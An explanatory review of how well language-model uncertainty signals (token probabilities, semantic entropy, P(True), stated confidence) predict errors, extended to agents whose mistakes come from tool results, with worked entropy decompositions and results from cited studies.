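# How Reliable Uncertainty Signals from Language Models Are When Agents Call Tools and Retrieve Documents

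## What uncertainty signals are, and how well they work on single answers

Uncertainty quantification for language models means estimating how likely an output is to be wrong when the right answer isn't available. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Researchers estimate uncertainty from those probabilities, from how much the model's answers disagree when they ask it the same question several times, or from a number the model writes when they ask how sure it is. Any such number is an uncertainty signal. A confidence score measures the same thing on a reversed scale, so it is high when the output is probably right. A system with a good signal can send its doubtful answers to a person and accept the rest.

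Most of the methods date from a time when models only received a question and returned an answer. Models now also work as agents, carrying out a task over several steps by choosing actions and reading their results. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The software's response is the tool result, and the whole sequence of actions and results on one task is a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field (LLM stands for large language model), observes that existing work grew almost entirely out of single-turn question answering, whereas an agent's errors also come from its tools and its surroundings. It is therefore unclear whether the old signals still predict correctness in a run.

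Suppose a user asks an agent how much water a certain town used per resident last year. The agent finds a total of 6 million cubic metres in the water company's annual report and a population of 40,000 on another page. It divides the two in a code interpreter and answers 150 cubic metres. The model could have made its own mistakes, such as searching for the wrong town or dividing the wrong way round, but in this case it made none. However, the population page dates from an old census, and the town now has 50,000 residents, so the right answer is 120. The error came from a tool result and had nothing to do with the model's choice of words. If the user repeats the question ten times, the agent may well find the same page each time.

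### Three families of signal

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities behind one answer. Write $p_j$ for the probability that the model gave to the $j$-th token of its answer $y$, given the question and the tokens before it, and $L$ for the number of tokens. The sequence probability is the product

$$SP(y)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j,$$

and its negative logarithm serves as an uncertainty score. Every factor is at most 1, so long answers score badly however probable each word was: ten tokens at 0.95 apiece give 0.60, and a hundred give 0.006. Length-normalized probability takes the geometric mean instead,

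$$LNSP(y)=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Big)^{1/L},$$

which is 0.95 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, normalize in this way and concede that the step has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. It also has a cost. One very doubtful token, perhaps the one that carries the date or the name, vanishes in the average over a long sentence, and for that reason some researchers use the lowest token probability in the answer as the score.

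These scores look only at the tokens that ended up in the answer. Token entropy looks at the alternatives too. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. Over the $K$ most likely tokens at position $j$, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, it is

$$TE_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{j,k}\log p_{j,k}.$$

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, convert this to a confidence score between 0 and 1, $1-TE_j/\log K$, and then average the score over the answer. All the token-based signals need only one answer and almost no extra computation, but they require a provider that releases token probabilities. GPT-4, for example, was initially offered without them.

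Sampling-based signals can do without the probabilities. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens that the answers can differ, and measures how far they do. The simplest measure is agreement across samples, the share of $K$ answers $a_i$ that match the most common one, $\hat a$:

$$SC=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a].$$

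That works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings and the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by measuring entropy over meanings. Their method samples a set of answers, sorts them into groups $c$ that share a meaning, adds up the probability in each group, and takes the entropy of the result:

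$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s$ is a sampled answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A general language model, or a small one trained for natural language inference (NLI), judges whether they do. NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can serve as an estimate of $P(c\mid x)$. For example, if eight of ten answers mean one thing and two mean another, semantic entropy is 0.50, using natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten have the same meaning and 2.30 if no two do.

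The grouping can be wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes gave the launch of a television service as a year and sometimes as a full date in that year, and the method treated these as different answers. Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any one answer, which Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) give as a reason for leaving such methods out of their main comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. If eight samples give one answer and two give another, the entropy is 0.50 whichever answer the user receives. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since ten samples require ten generations plus the comparisons between them.

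The third family is self-report. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when someone shows it a question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is correct:

$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{“True”}\mid x,y).$$

P(True), introduced by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. It requires one short extra query and access to one token's probability. Farquhar and colleagues tested a more demanding version, in which the model first sees a batch of its own sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. Stated confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities. The prompt asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model either writes a probability freely or picks from a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".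 A variant leaves out the number and has a second model judge how much hedging, such as "probably" or "might", the answer contains.

### Ranking and calibration

A signal can do two different jobs, and success at one says little about the other. Suppose a model answers four questions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and that the first two answers are right and the last two wrong. Every right answer scores above every wrong one. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

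$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_i>c_j\mid h_i=1,\;h_j=0),$$

where $c$ is the confidence and $h$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ties count half. Guessing gives 0.5. The four answers give a perfect 1. Yet the average confidence is 0.875, and only half the answers are right.

Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between accuracy and mean confidence,

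$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

With bins a tenth wide, the two right answers have a gap of 0.075, the two wrong ones have a gap of 0.825, and the ECE is 0.45. With a single bin the ECE would be 0.375, so it depends on the binning. The Brier score avoids bins by taking the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(c_i-h_i)^2$, which is 0.34 here. Lower is better for both. A model that gave all four answers a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, both better than the scores above. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical confidences can't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

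The measure that matters depends on how the signal will be used. Someone who can tune a threshold on past cases needs good ranking, and a threshold of 0.87 would perfectly separate the correct answers from the wrong ones among the four. Weighing the harm of a mistake against how likely it is requires an accurate probability.

Tao and colleagues also found a low correlation between ECE and AUROC, in places close to zero, when they ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe" from a 32-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on trivia questions, then asked the model for its confidence again. It now almost always stated either 95% or 65%. ECE worsened from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The answers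 at 95% were mostly right and the ones at 65% mostly wrong, and AUROC depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

The AUROC for a pooled set of tasks can differ from the average of the tasks' separate AUROCs. This matters for agents, which handle many kinds of task under one threshold. Suppose one task has a right answer scored 0.9 and a wrong one scored 0.8, and another has a right answer scored 0.6 and a wrong one scored 0.5. Each task alone has an AUROC of 1. When they are pooled, the right answer at 0.6 ranks below the wrong one at 0.8, so three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 0.75. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) made this point about tests on function calls in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, and it applies to any benchmark that reports its tasks separately.

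### How answer length distorts the scores

AUROC is reliable only if the answers are graded correctly. Researchers often have thousands of free-text answers to grade, so they use a program to decide which are correct. For years, this was often a word-overlap measure such as ROUGE-L, which compares the model's answer with a short reference answer. It may mark a long, correct answer wrong because only a small part of the answer's words appear in the reference. Sequence probability also gives long answers low scores, for the arithmetical reason above, so it can appear to detect errors when it is only detecting length.

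*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows when marking errors do harm. If the errors are independent of the signal, they add noise, which at worst moves every signal's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. If the errors correlate with the signal, the measured AUROC is biased, and more data will not fix it. The paper also tests eight signals with seven marking methods, on four datasets and four models, and checks the marking against human grades for 450 answers. The ranking of the signals changed with the marking method. Using only the number of tokens in the answer as a signal was competitive with real uncertainty methods when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity. It came last when a language model marked the answers, which was the marking method that agreed best with the human grades.

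They recommend grading answers with a language model, after first checking its grades against human grades. They warn that the same problem returns if one model both produces the signal and grades the answers. An easy safeguard, which Ye and colleagues adopted, is to also report how well length alone scores. If length scores well, the other numbers in the table are suspect.

### Factual questions

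The tests on single answers mostly use small open models or commercial models from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. These tests are still the baseline for the agent studies, many of which use models of the same size and age.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration improved with model size, and that models could judge their own answers with well-calibrated probabilities if the prompt contained some worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues compared signals over 30 combinations of model and dataset, with questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple arithmetic. They withheld the passages that contained the answers because models given those passages made too few mistakes to study. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with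 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for plain entropy over the word sequences.

Those figures have held up. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), published in November, reports results for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, on the same five datasets. Semantic entropy has an average AUROC of 0.789, ranging from 0.724 on questions that people had typed into Google to 0.842 on biomedical ones. Entropy over word sequences averages 0.741 and P(True) 0.656. Counting meanings instead of word sequences raises the AUROC by 0.16 on the biomedical questions. On the arithmetic problems, where there are few ways to phrase a number, the two entropies differ by 0.006, well within the error of 0.02. Because the datasets are the same and the model is similar, this is closer to a replication than to new evidence about current systems. A good signal on a factual question can be expected to have an AUROC a little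 under 0.8, which means it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this seems to help them say how sure they are. Yoon and colleagues compared six such models with ordinary models built on the same base, using six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of stated confidence. On trivia, for example, GLM-Z1 scored an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for its ordinary counterpart, though the two were almost equally accurate. The published results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error and puts six of the comparisons in doubt, but the other four models also favor reasoning.

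The follow-up experiments make it fairly clear that slow reasoning in the chain of thought improves confidence estimates. When the researchers cut the reasoning short at every tenth of its length and asked for a confidence each time, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the chain grew, but the ordinary models did not. Removing the detours, where a model tries another approach or backtracks, raised ECE on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Adding three examples of slow reasoning to the prompt was enough to improve ordinary models too.

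The improvement is relative, however, as the reasoning models still rarely stated a confidence under 55%. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59, not far above guessing. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work finding that models are systematically overconfident and that the problem worsens after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most reasoning models. These findings need not conflict with the improvement, since a reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model from the same family and still be overconfident. The effect of the training is also separate from the effect of thinking at length before answering.

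Repeated sampling adds more, at a price. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each sample. They compared stated confidence, agreement across samples, and a plain average of the two:

| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
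|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both averaged, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both averaged, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples works better with two samples than either signal alone does with eight. This must be partly because agreement between two samples has only two possible values, which leaves most pairs of answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals correlate weakly at first and more strongly as samples accumulate, so adding the second signal helps most when there are few samples. The weights given to the two signals make little difference, as long as neither is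 zero.

The signals performed below their averages in some subjects. In law, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574 from one sample and only 0.594 from eight. Agreement reached 0.668, and the combination reached 0.681. Results in history were not much better. Tao and colleagues found the same divide with different methods. Over their 80 models, signals ranked answers more than 10% better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. They suggest that the structure of reasoning problems gives a model more to base its confidence on. Agents that look things up often face the other kind of question, which depends on knowing a particular fact.

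Surprisingly, in their comparison of methods, hedging language, as judged by a second model, beat both token probabilities and stated numbers by about 10%. They caution that they had tested the judging model only on a small scale, and that the signal was partly an accident for the smallest models. These models often failed to follow the instructions, the judge counted this as uncertainty, and those answers tended to be wrong anyway. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated, which shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee good uncertainty signals.

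### Code

Code matters here because agents write so much of it, often as a step in a larger task. Its correctness is also more clear-cut, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested the signals on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families.

Semantic entropy in its usual form failed almost completely. The NLI model that groups answers by meaning was trained on ordinary sentences, and it put nearly all the programs for a given problem into one group, whether or not they did the same thing. With one group, the entropy is zero, so the signal cannot rank the answers. Bouchard and colleagues replaced the NLI model with a language model that judges whether two programs would return the same output for every valid input, and they call the result functional entropy.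 The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models.

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Token entropy, most doubtful token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Semantic entropy with NLI | 0.50–0.53, one model at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
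| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

Functional entropy or one of two closely related measures ranked first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Functional entropy required ten samples per problem plus calls to the judge, although five samples captured most of the gain. Among the signals that take little compute, the highest entropy of any single token did best, and in Python it clearly beat the average over all tokens. This fits the worry about averages, since one token can determine whether a program of two hundred tokens is correct.

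Results vary as much between programming languages as between signals. No method scored above 0.71 in Java. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that Java's compulsory boilerplate makes the samples similar regardless of what the model knows, and that SQL's narrow grammar keeps token probabilities high even in wrong queries. Neither explanation has been tested separately, but both are relevant to agents, because tool calls are also short and rigid in form.

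Code offers one further signal because it can be run. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) describes a method that has the model write its own test cases, runs the program on them in a sandbox, and uses the share that pass as the confidence score. If the model has misread the problem, however, its tests may repeat the mistake, and the incorrect program will pass them all.

### Errors that repeat themselves

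All the sampling methods rely on the assumption that a model that lacks the correct answer will give different answers across samples. This is often true. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw would have produced something else. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, and ten samples reveal the inconsistency. They excluded from their claim cases where a model picked up a misconception in training and repeats it every time.

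*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B was asked general-knowledge questions ten times each, it gave the identical output all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. Semantic entropy is zero for these hallucinations, so they rank level with the model's most reliable answers, and no threshold can separate the two. The 12% is a lower bound on the share of hallucinations with zero semantic entropy, because it excludes wrong answers that varied in wording but kept the same meaning.

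The share of errors that persist through resampling is far higher among the errors a system is most likely to let through. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which models gave a probability of 0.95 or more. Over 68% of the errors among these answers persisted through ten resamplings, and the AUROC of agreement across samples was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Some of that drop comes from the selection, because filtering for confident answers removes the doubtful ones, where errors are easier for any signal to detect. But a system that already withholds its doubtful answers has to detect errors among the confident ones that remain. The entropy of the final token distribution did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, because a little probability stays on other tokens even when the leading one has 0.95.

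In these experiments, the repeated error came from the model itself. The outdated population figure in the water example comes from a web page, but it would make ten runs agree just as strongly.

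## What probability theory says about errors that come from a tool

Unlike the outdated web page, some tool errors vary from one run to the next. A signal could in principle detect those errors, depending on where in the run it is measured. Entropy is convenient here because the entropy of a multi-step process is a sum with one term per step. In *Tools in the Loop*, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) derived the terms for the simplest case, in which a model makes one tool call and then answers.

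### The entropy of an answer that depends on a tool

A user asks a question $x$, the model writes a tool call $a$, the tool returns a result $z$, and the model reads the result and writes an answer $y$. For example, $x$ might describe a patient and ask which treatment is suitable. The call $a$ then lists the patient's measurements, $z$ is the diagnosis from a medical classifier, and $y$ is the treatment. The probability of the whole sequence is

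$$p(y,z,a\mid x)=p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid a)\,p(a\mid x).$$

The factors, from right to left, are the model's choice of call, the tool's result, and the model's answer. The formula assumes that the result depends only on the call, and that the call affects the answer only through the result. The second assumption is a simplification, because an agent's call normally stays in its prompt, where the agent might detect that it had looked up the wrong patient.

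Write $H$ for entropy, measured here in bits (with logarithms to base 2), so that a fair coin has an entropy of 1. A bar means "given": $H(y\mid z,x)$ is the average entropy of the answer once the question and the tool result are fixed. The entropy of the call, result and answer together can be split up in the order in which they happen,

$$H(y,z,a\mid x)=H(a\mid x)+H(z\mid a)+H(y\mid z,x),$$

or starting from the answer and working back,

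$$H(y,z,a\mid x)=H(y\mid x)+H(a\mid x,y)+H(z\mid y,a).$$

(The question is fixed throughout, so the terms for the tool leave it out.) The two right-hand sides are equal, which gives

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)+H(a\mid x)-H(z\mid y,a)-H(a\mid x,y).$$

The left-hand side measures how much the answer varies when the whole process is rerun from the question. The three positive terms are the variation from the model's last step, the tool, and the model's choice of call. The two negative terms remove variation that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a weather service returns either −3 or −5 degrees with equal probability, and the question is whether it is freezing. The tool's entropy $H(z\mid a)$ is 1 bit, but the answer is "yes" either way. Knowing the answer doesn't help to guess the temperature, so $H(z\mid y,a)$ is also 1 bit and the two terms cancel.

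Most uncertainty signals for agents come from the end of the process, when the tool result is already in the prompt. The token probabilities of the answer are then conditional on that result, and so are any extra answers that a researcher samples from the same prompt. Both measure only $H(y\mid z,x)$. Under the model's assumptions, the other four terms add up to the mutual information between the answer and the tool result, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

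$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+I(y;z\mid x).$$

The more closely a model follows its tool, the larger the share of the total uncertainty that the usual signals leave out. If the model always repeats the tool result, its last step has zero entropy, however unreliable the tool is.

### A tool that is right 70% of the time

Take a yes/no question whose correct answer is yes. The model always makes the same call, the tool returns the right verdict 70% of the time, and the model repeats whatever verdict it gets 99% of the time. The entropy of the last step is

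$$H(y\mid z,x)=-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx 0.08,$$

and the same calculation with 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.88 for the tool. The final answer is yes with probability $0.7\times0.99+0.3\times0.01=0.696$, so its true entropy is 0.89 bits. A signal that someone reads off after the tool result has arrived therefore registers 0.08 bits out of 0.89. It shows a model that is 99% sure of answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

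The figure of 99% is too high for many real cases in which the tool is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered tool results before 14 models saw them and counted how often the false content ended up in the final answer. When the false content was plausible, this happened on average 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries written by another language model, and 35.5% for a code interpreter. Rates for individual models ranged from 4.9% to 60.4% with the interpreter. The average reached 94.7% when a second model read a long document for the agent and answered questions about it.

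A model's uncertainty may help reveal a tool's errors if the model sometimes rejects wrong results. If it repeated right verdicts 99% of the time but wrong ones only 68% of the time, the entropy of its last step would be 0.90 bits after a wrong verdict and 0.08 bits after a right one. The usual signal would then detect the tool's errors rather well. This requires the model to have a 68% chance of repeating the wrong verdict each time it answers the same question. If it instead always repeated the wrong verdict on 68% of questions and never on the others, the average would be the same but the last step would have no entropy. The averages that Yang and colleagues report don't distinguish between these two cases.

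### The strong tool approximation

The two negative terms in the formula are difficult to compute. To find $H(a\mid x,y)$, for instance, one has to consider every call that the model might have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy avoid the problem by assuming what they call a strong tool. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy state two conditions for this. The answer must nearly determine the tool result, so that $H(z\mid y,a)\approx0$, and it must reveal almost nothing about the call that the question didn't already reveal, so that $H(a\mid x)-H(a\mid x,y)\approx0$. What remains is

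$$STA(x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a).$$

"Strong" describes how much the answer depends on the tool, not how accurate the tool is. A second version uses semantic entropy for the first term.

In the yes/no example, the approximation gives 0.96 bits, but the true value is 0.89. The difference is $H(z\mid y,a)$, the uncertainty that remains about the tool's output once the answer is known. If the final answer is no, the tool probably returned no, but there is a 2.3% chance that it returned yes and the model reversed it. The model can also reverse a wrong verdict and end up with the right answer. In such cases the variation in the two steps partly cancels, but the approximation counts both in full. For a tool that guesses at random, the approximation gives 1.08 bits, but a yes/no answer can have at most 1.

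The approximation can also be too low, because it leaves out uncertainty about which call the agent makes. For example, suppose two towns share a name but have different figures, and the agent looks up one of them at random. The true entropy is 1 bit, but the approximation is zero because the lookup is exact and the model repeats what it finds. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect this problem to grow when the agent has several tools to choose from. They also expect the approximation to get worse over several rounds of tool calls, as early errors accumulate.

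### Tests with a tool of known reliability

They tested the approximation on three sets of 150 questions. Two were based on classic classification datasets, one on iris species and the other on diabetes. They generated new data points resembling the originals and had GPT-4o turn each into a short story problem. In one story, Sarah wants one species of iris and Emma wants another. They find a flower with given measurements, and the question is who will take it home. The tool was a simulated classifier. For half the questions it picked a class at random, and for the other half it gave the correct class a high probability.

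The third set used yes/no questions from BoolQ, a collection that pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The tool was a document search that had the relevant passage for only half the questions. It compared the question with every passage, turned the similarity scores of the five best matches into probabilities, and drew one passage at random. The tool's entropy was the entropy of those five probabilities.

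The table gives the AUROC for each signal, using the semantic version of the answer's entropy.

| Questions | Model | Answer entropy after the tool result | Tool entropy | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Llama-3-8B | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| Iris | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.642 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| Iris | Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes | Llama-3-8B | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
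| Diabetes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes | Mistral-7B | 0.516 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| BoolQ | Llama-3-8B | 0.570 | 0.629 | 0.648 |
| BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.662 | 0.635 | 0.675 |
| BoolQ | Mistral-7B | 0.502 | 0.667 | 0.668 |

The sum scores higher than the answer's entropy in every row, often by more than 0.1. Much of this gain comes from the tool's entropy, which scores higher than the answer's entropy in seven of the nine rows even though it contains no information about the model. Adding the answer's entropy to the tool's clearly helps in some rows, such as Llama-3-8B on diabetes, but raises the score by only 0.001 in two others. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little because the sets are small, and the classifier tests used only 120 of the 150 questions for scoring.

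Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also tried the full formula, training small models on the other 30 questions to estimate its negative terms. The result scored below the simple sum in all six classifier tests, which they attribute to the small amount of training data. Replacing semantic entropy with plain entropy over word sequences made the sum worse in eight of the nine rows. The exception was Mistral-7B on BoolQ, where the answer's plain entropy alone scored best, at 0.711.

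The classifier tests were close to a best case, because the tool's reported uncertainty was high on exactly the questions where it was guessing. If the tool were always right on the other half of the questions, and the model always repeated the tool's answer, the tool's entropy alone would have an AUROC of 0.875 on iris and 0.83 on diabetes. The models were also small and are now old. The tests support the modest conclusion that a tool's uncertainty is worth adding to the model's if the tool measures it accurately.

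### Where the tool's uncertainty would come from

Few tools provide such a measure. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy assume that $H(z\mid a)$ is known, which is reasonable for a classifier that outputs a probability for each class. But a search engine returns a list of pages, a database returns a row, and a code interpreter returns a number, normally without a probability that the result is correct.

The document probabilities in the BoolQ test are a substitute, but they measure how clearly one passage stands out as relevant, not whether it is true. They can help when the collection has nothing useful on a question, since no passage then stands out. In the water example, though, the page with the old census figure may match the agent's query far better than any other page, and the entropy of the search would then be close to zero.

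The meaning of $p(z\mid a)$ also depends on how the tool makes errors. A tool that is right 70% of the time might err at random on each call, so that a second call can correct the first. Or it might always give the same response to the same call and be wrong on 30% of questions. Rerunning the agent from the start exposes the random tool's errors but not the fixed tool's, because the fixed tool repeats its wrong verdicts every time. For the fixed tool, the 0.88 bits measure a user's uncertainty about whether this question is among the 30% it gets wrong, and the number has to come from records of the tool's past accuracy.

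Lin and colleagues use the standard terms for this distinction. They call uncertainty about a tool aleatoric (due to chance) if the tool is noisy, and epistemic (due to missing knowledge) if the agent doesn't know how reliable the tool is. They add that the distinction is less clear for an agent, because it can repeat a query or check a second source and so reduce uncertainty that seemed to be due to chance.

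In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that a tool returned to data-analysis agents, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. The underlying tables stayed intact, and the tool gave no error message. Across three agent frameworks running a GPT model, the share of tasks solved fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. When Tao and Yin altered only one result, running the agent a second time helped, because later calls returned clean data. When they altered results repeatedly, agents sometimes adopted a wrong answer even after checking it with a fresh tool call.

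### Spread is not error

An answer can be wrong even when every step that produced it has zero entropy. Suppose a user asks for the percentage growth in a company's sales from 80 to 100. The right calculation is 20/80, or 25%, but the agent always divides by the new figure and sends 20/100 to the code interpreter. The interpreter correctly returns 0.20, and the agent reports growth of 20%. The agent always makes the same call, so $H(a\mid x)=0$. The interpreter always returns the same result for the same calculation, so $H(z\mid a)=0$. The agent always repeats that result, so $H(y\mid z,x)=0$. The entropy of the answer is therefore also zero.

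The entropy calculation is exact, but the definition of entropy doesn't include the correct answer. The same is true in the yes/no example. If the tool were right only 30% of the time, every entropy would stay the same, but the agent would be wrong 70% of the time. Entropy predicts errors only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones. Dividing by the wrong number every time is a systematic reasoning error, a kind that Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy does not directly address.

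Models do use wrong formulas in practice. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) analyzes 80 financial problems that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got wrong while writing programs to solve them. Wrong formulas were one of four kinds of error, and they became more common as the problems got harder. But the best current agents probably rarely make a mistake as basic as the one in the sales example. On *TreasuryQA Bench*, a benchmark from October 2026 (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), ten agents did best on questions about percentage changes, which they answered correctly in 63% of attempts.

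Some repeated errors in the same benchmark clearly came from the source. The agents had to find one exact figure in an archive of scanned US Treasury records, using a tool that turned the scans into text. One question asked how much the Census Bureau's spending on salaries and expenses had changed from 1979 to 1980. The printed subtotal for 1979 is wrong by about $10,000, as the rows above it show. Eight of 30 attempts used that subtotal and answered 9.13% instead of 9.11%. Across the benchmark, 30 failed replies reported a printed figure even though the agent's check had pointed to the right one.

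Each agent tried each of the 70 tasks three times, which makes 700 combinations of agent and task. In 72 of them, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times. The solve rates imply that the agent was right all three times in another 178. So 29% of the 250 unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement was still informative, since 60% of all attempts failed. The benchmark is weighted towards faint, hard-to-read figures, so the share of unanimous answers that are wrong would probably be lower in ordinary work.

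Signals that don't rely on spread keep a little of their value when answers agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that small models, working without tools, had repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores were almost inevitable, because they selected the errors for having no spread. P(True), which has the model judge a single answer, scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on the same errors, which is weak but mostly better than guessing.

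A second model may be less useful for catching a tool's errors than for catching a model's own. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. In the Treasury benchmark, 62% of the wrong numbers matched one from at least one other agent, and the most common answer across all the agents was wrong on 20 of the 70 tasks. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the 62% counts a match with any of nine other agents. A difference in this direction still makes sense, because two models may have different gaps in their knowledge, but they read the same misprinted page through the same text reader.

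### Adding up a whole run

Real agents make many calls, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, extend the sum to a run of any length. Let $A_i$ be the agent's $i$-th action and $O_i$ the observation that follows, which may be a tool result or a message from a user. $E_i$ is the state of the environment, which consists of the log of the run so far and the contents of any database the agent works on. The uncertainty $U$ of a run with $T$ steps is

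$$U(\text{run})=U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\big].$$

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. $U$ can be the entropy or the negative log probability of what actually happened. Oh and colleagues observe that earlier methods for multi-step reasoning use only the action terms, sometimes averaging them or taking the largest. Their own scores for whole runs also average over the agent's actions alone, and often predicted success little better than chance.

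Lin and colleagues point out that if the observations are left out, the sum of the action terms isn't even the entropy of the actions alone, because each term treats the earlier tool results as fixed. For example, if a model always repeats the answer from the 70% tool, every action is certain given what came before. The action terms then add up to zero, although the agent answers yes in some runs and no in others.

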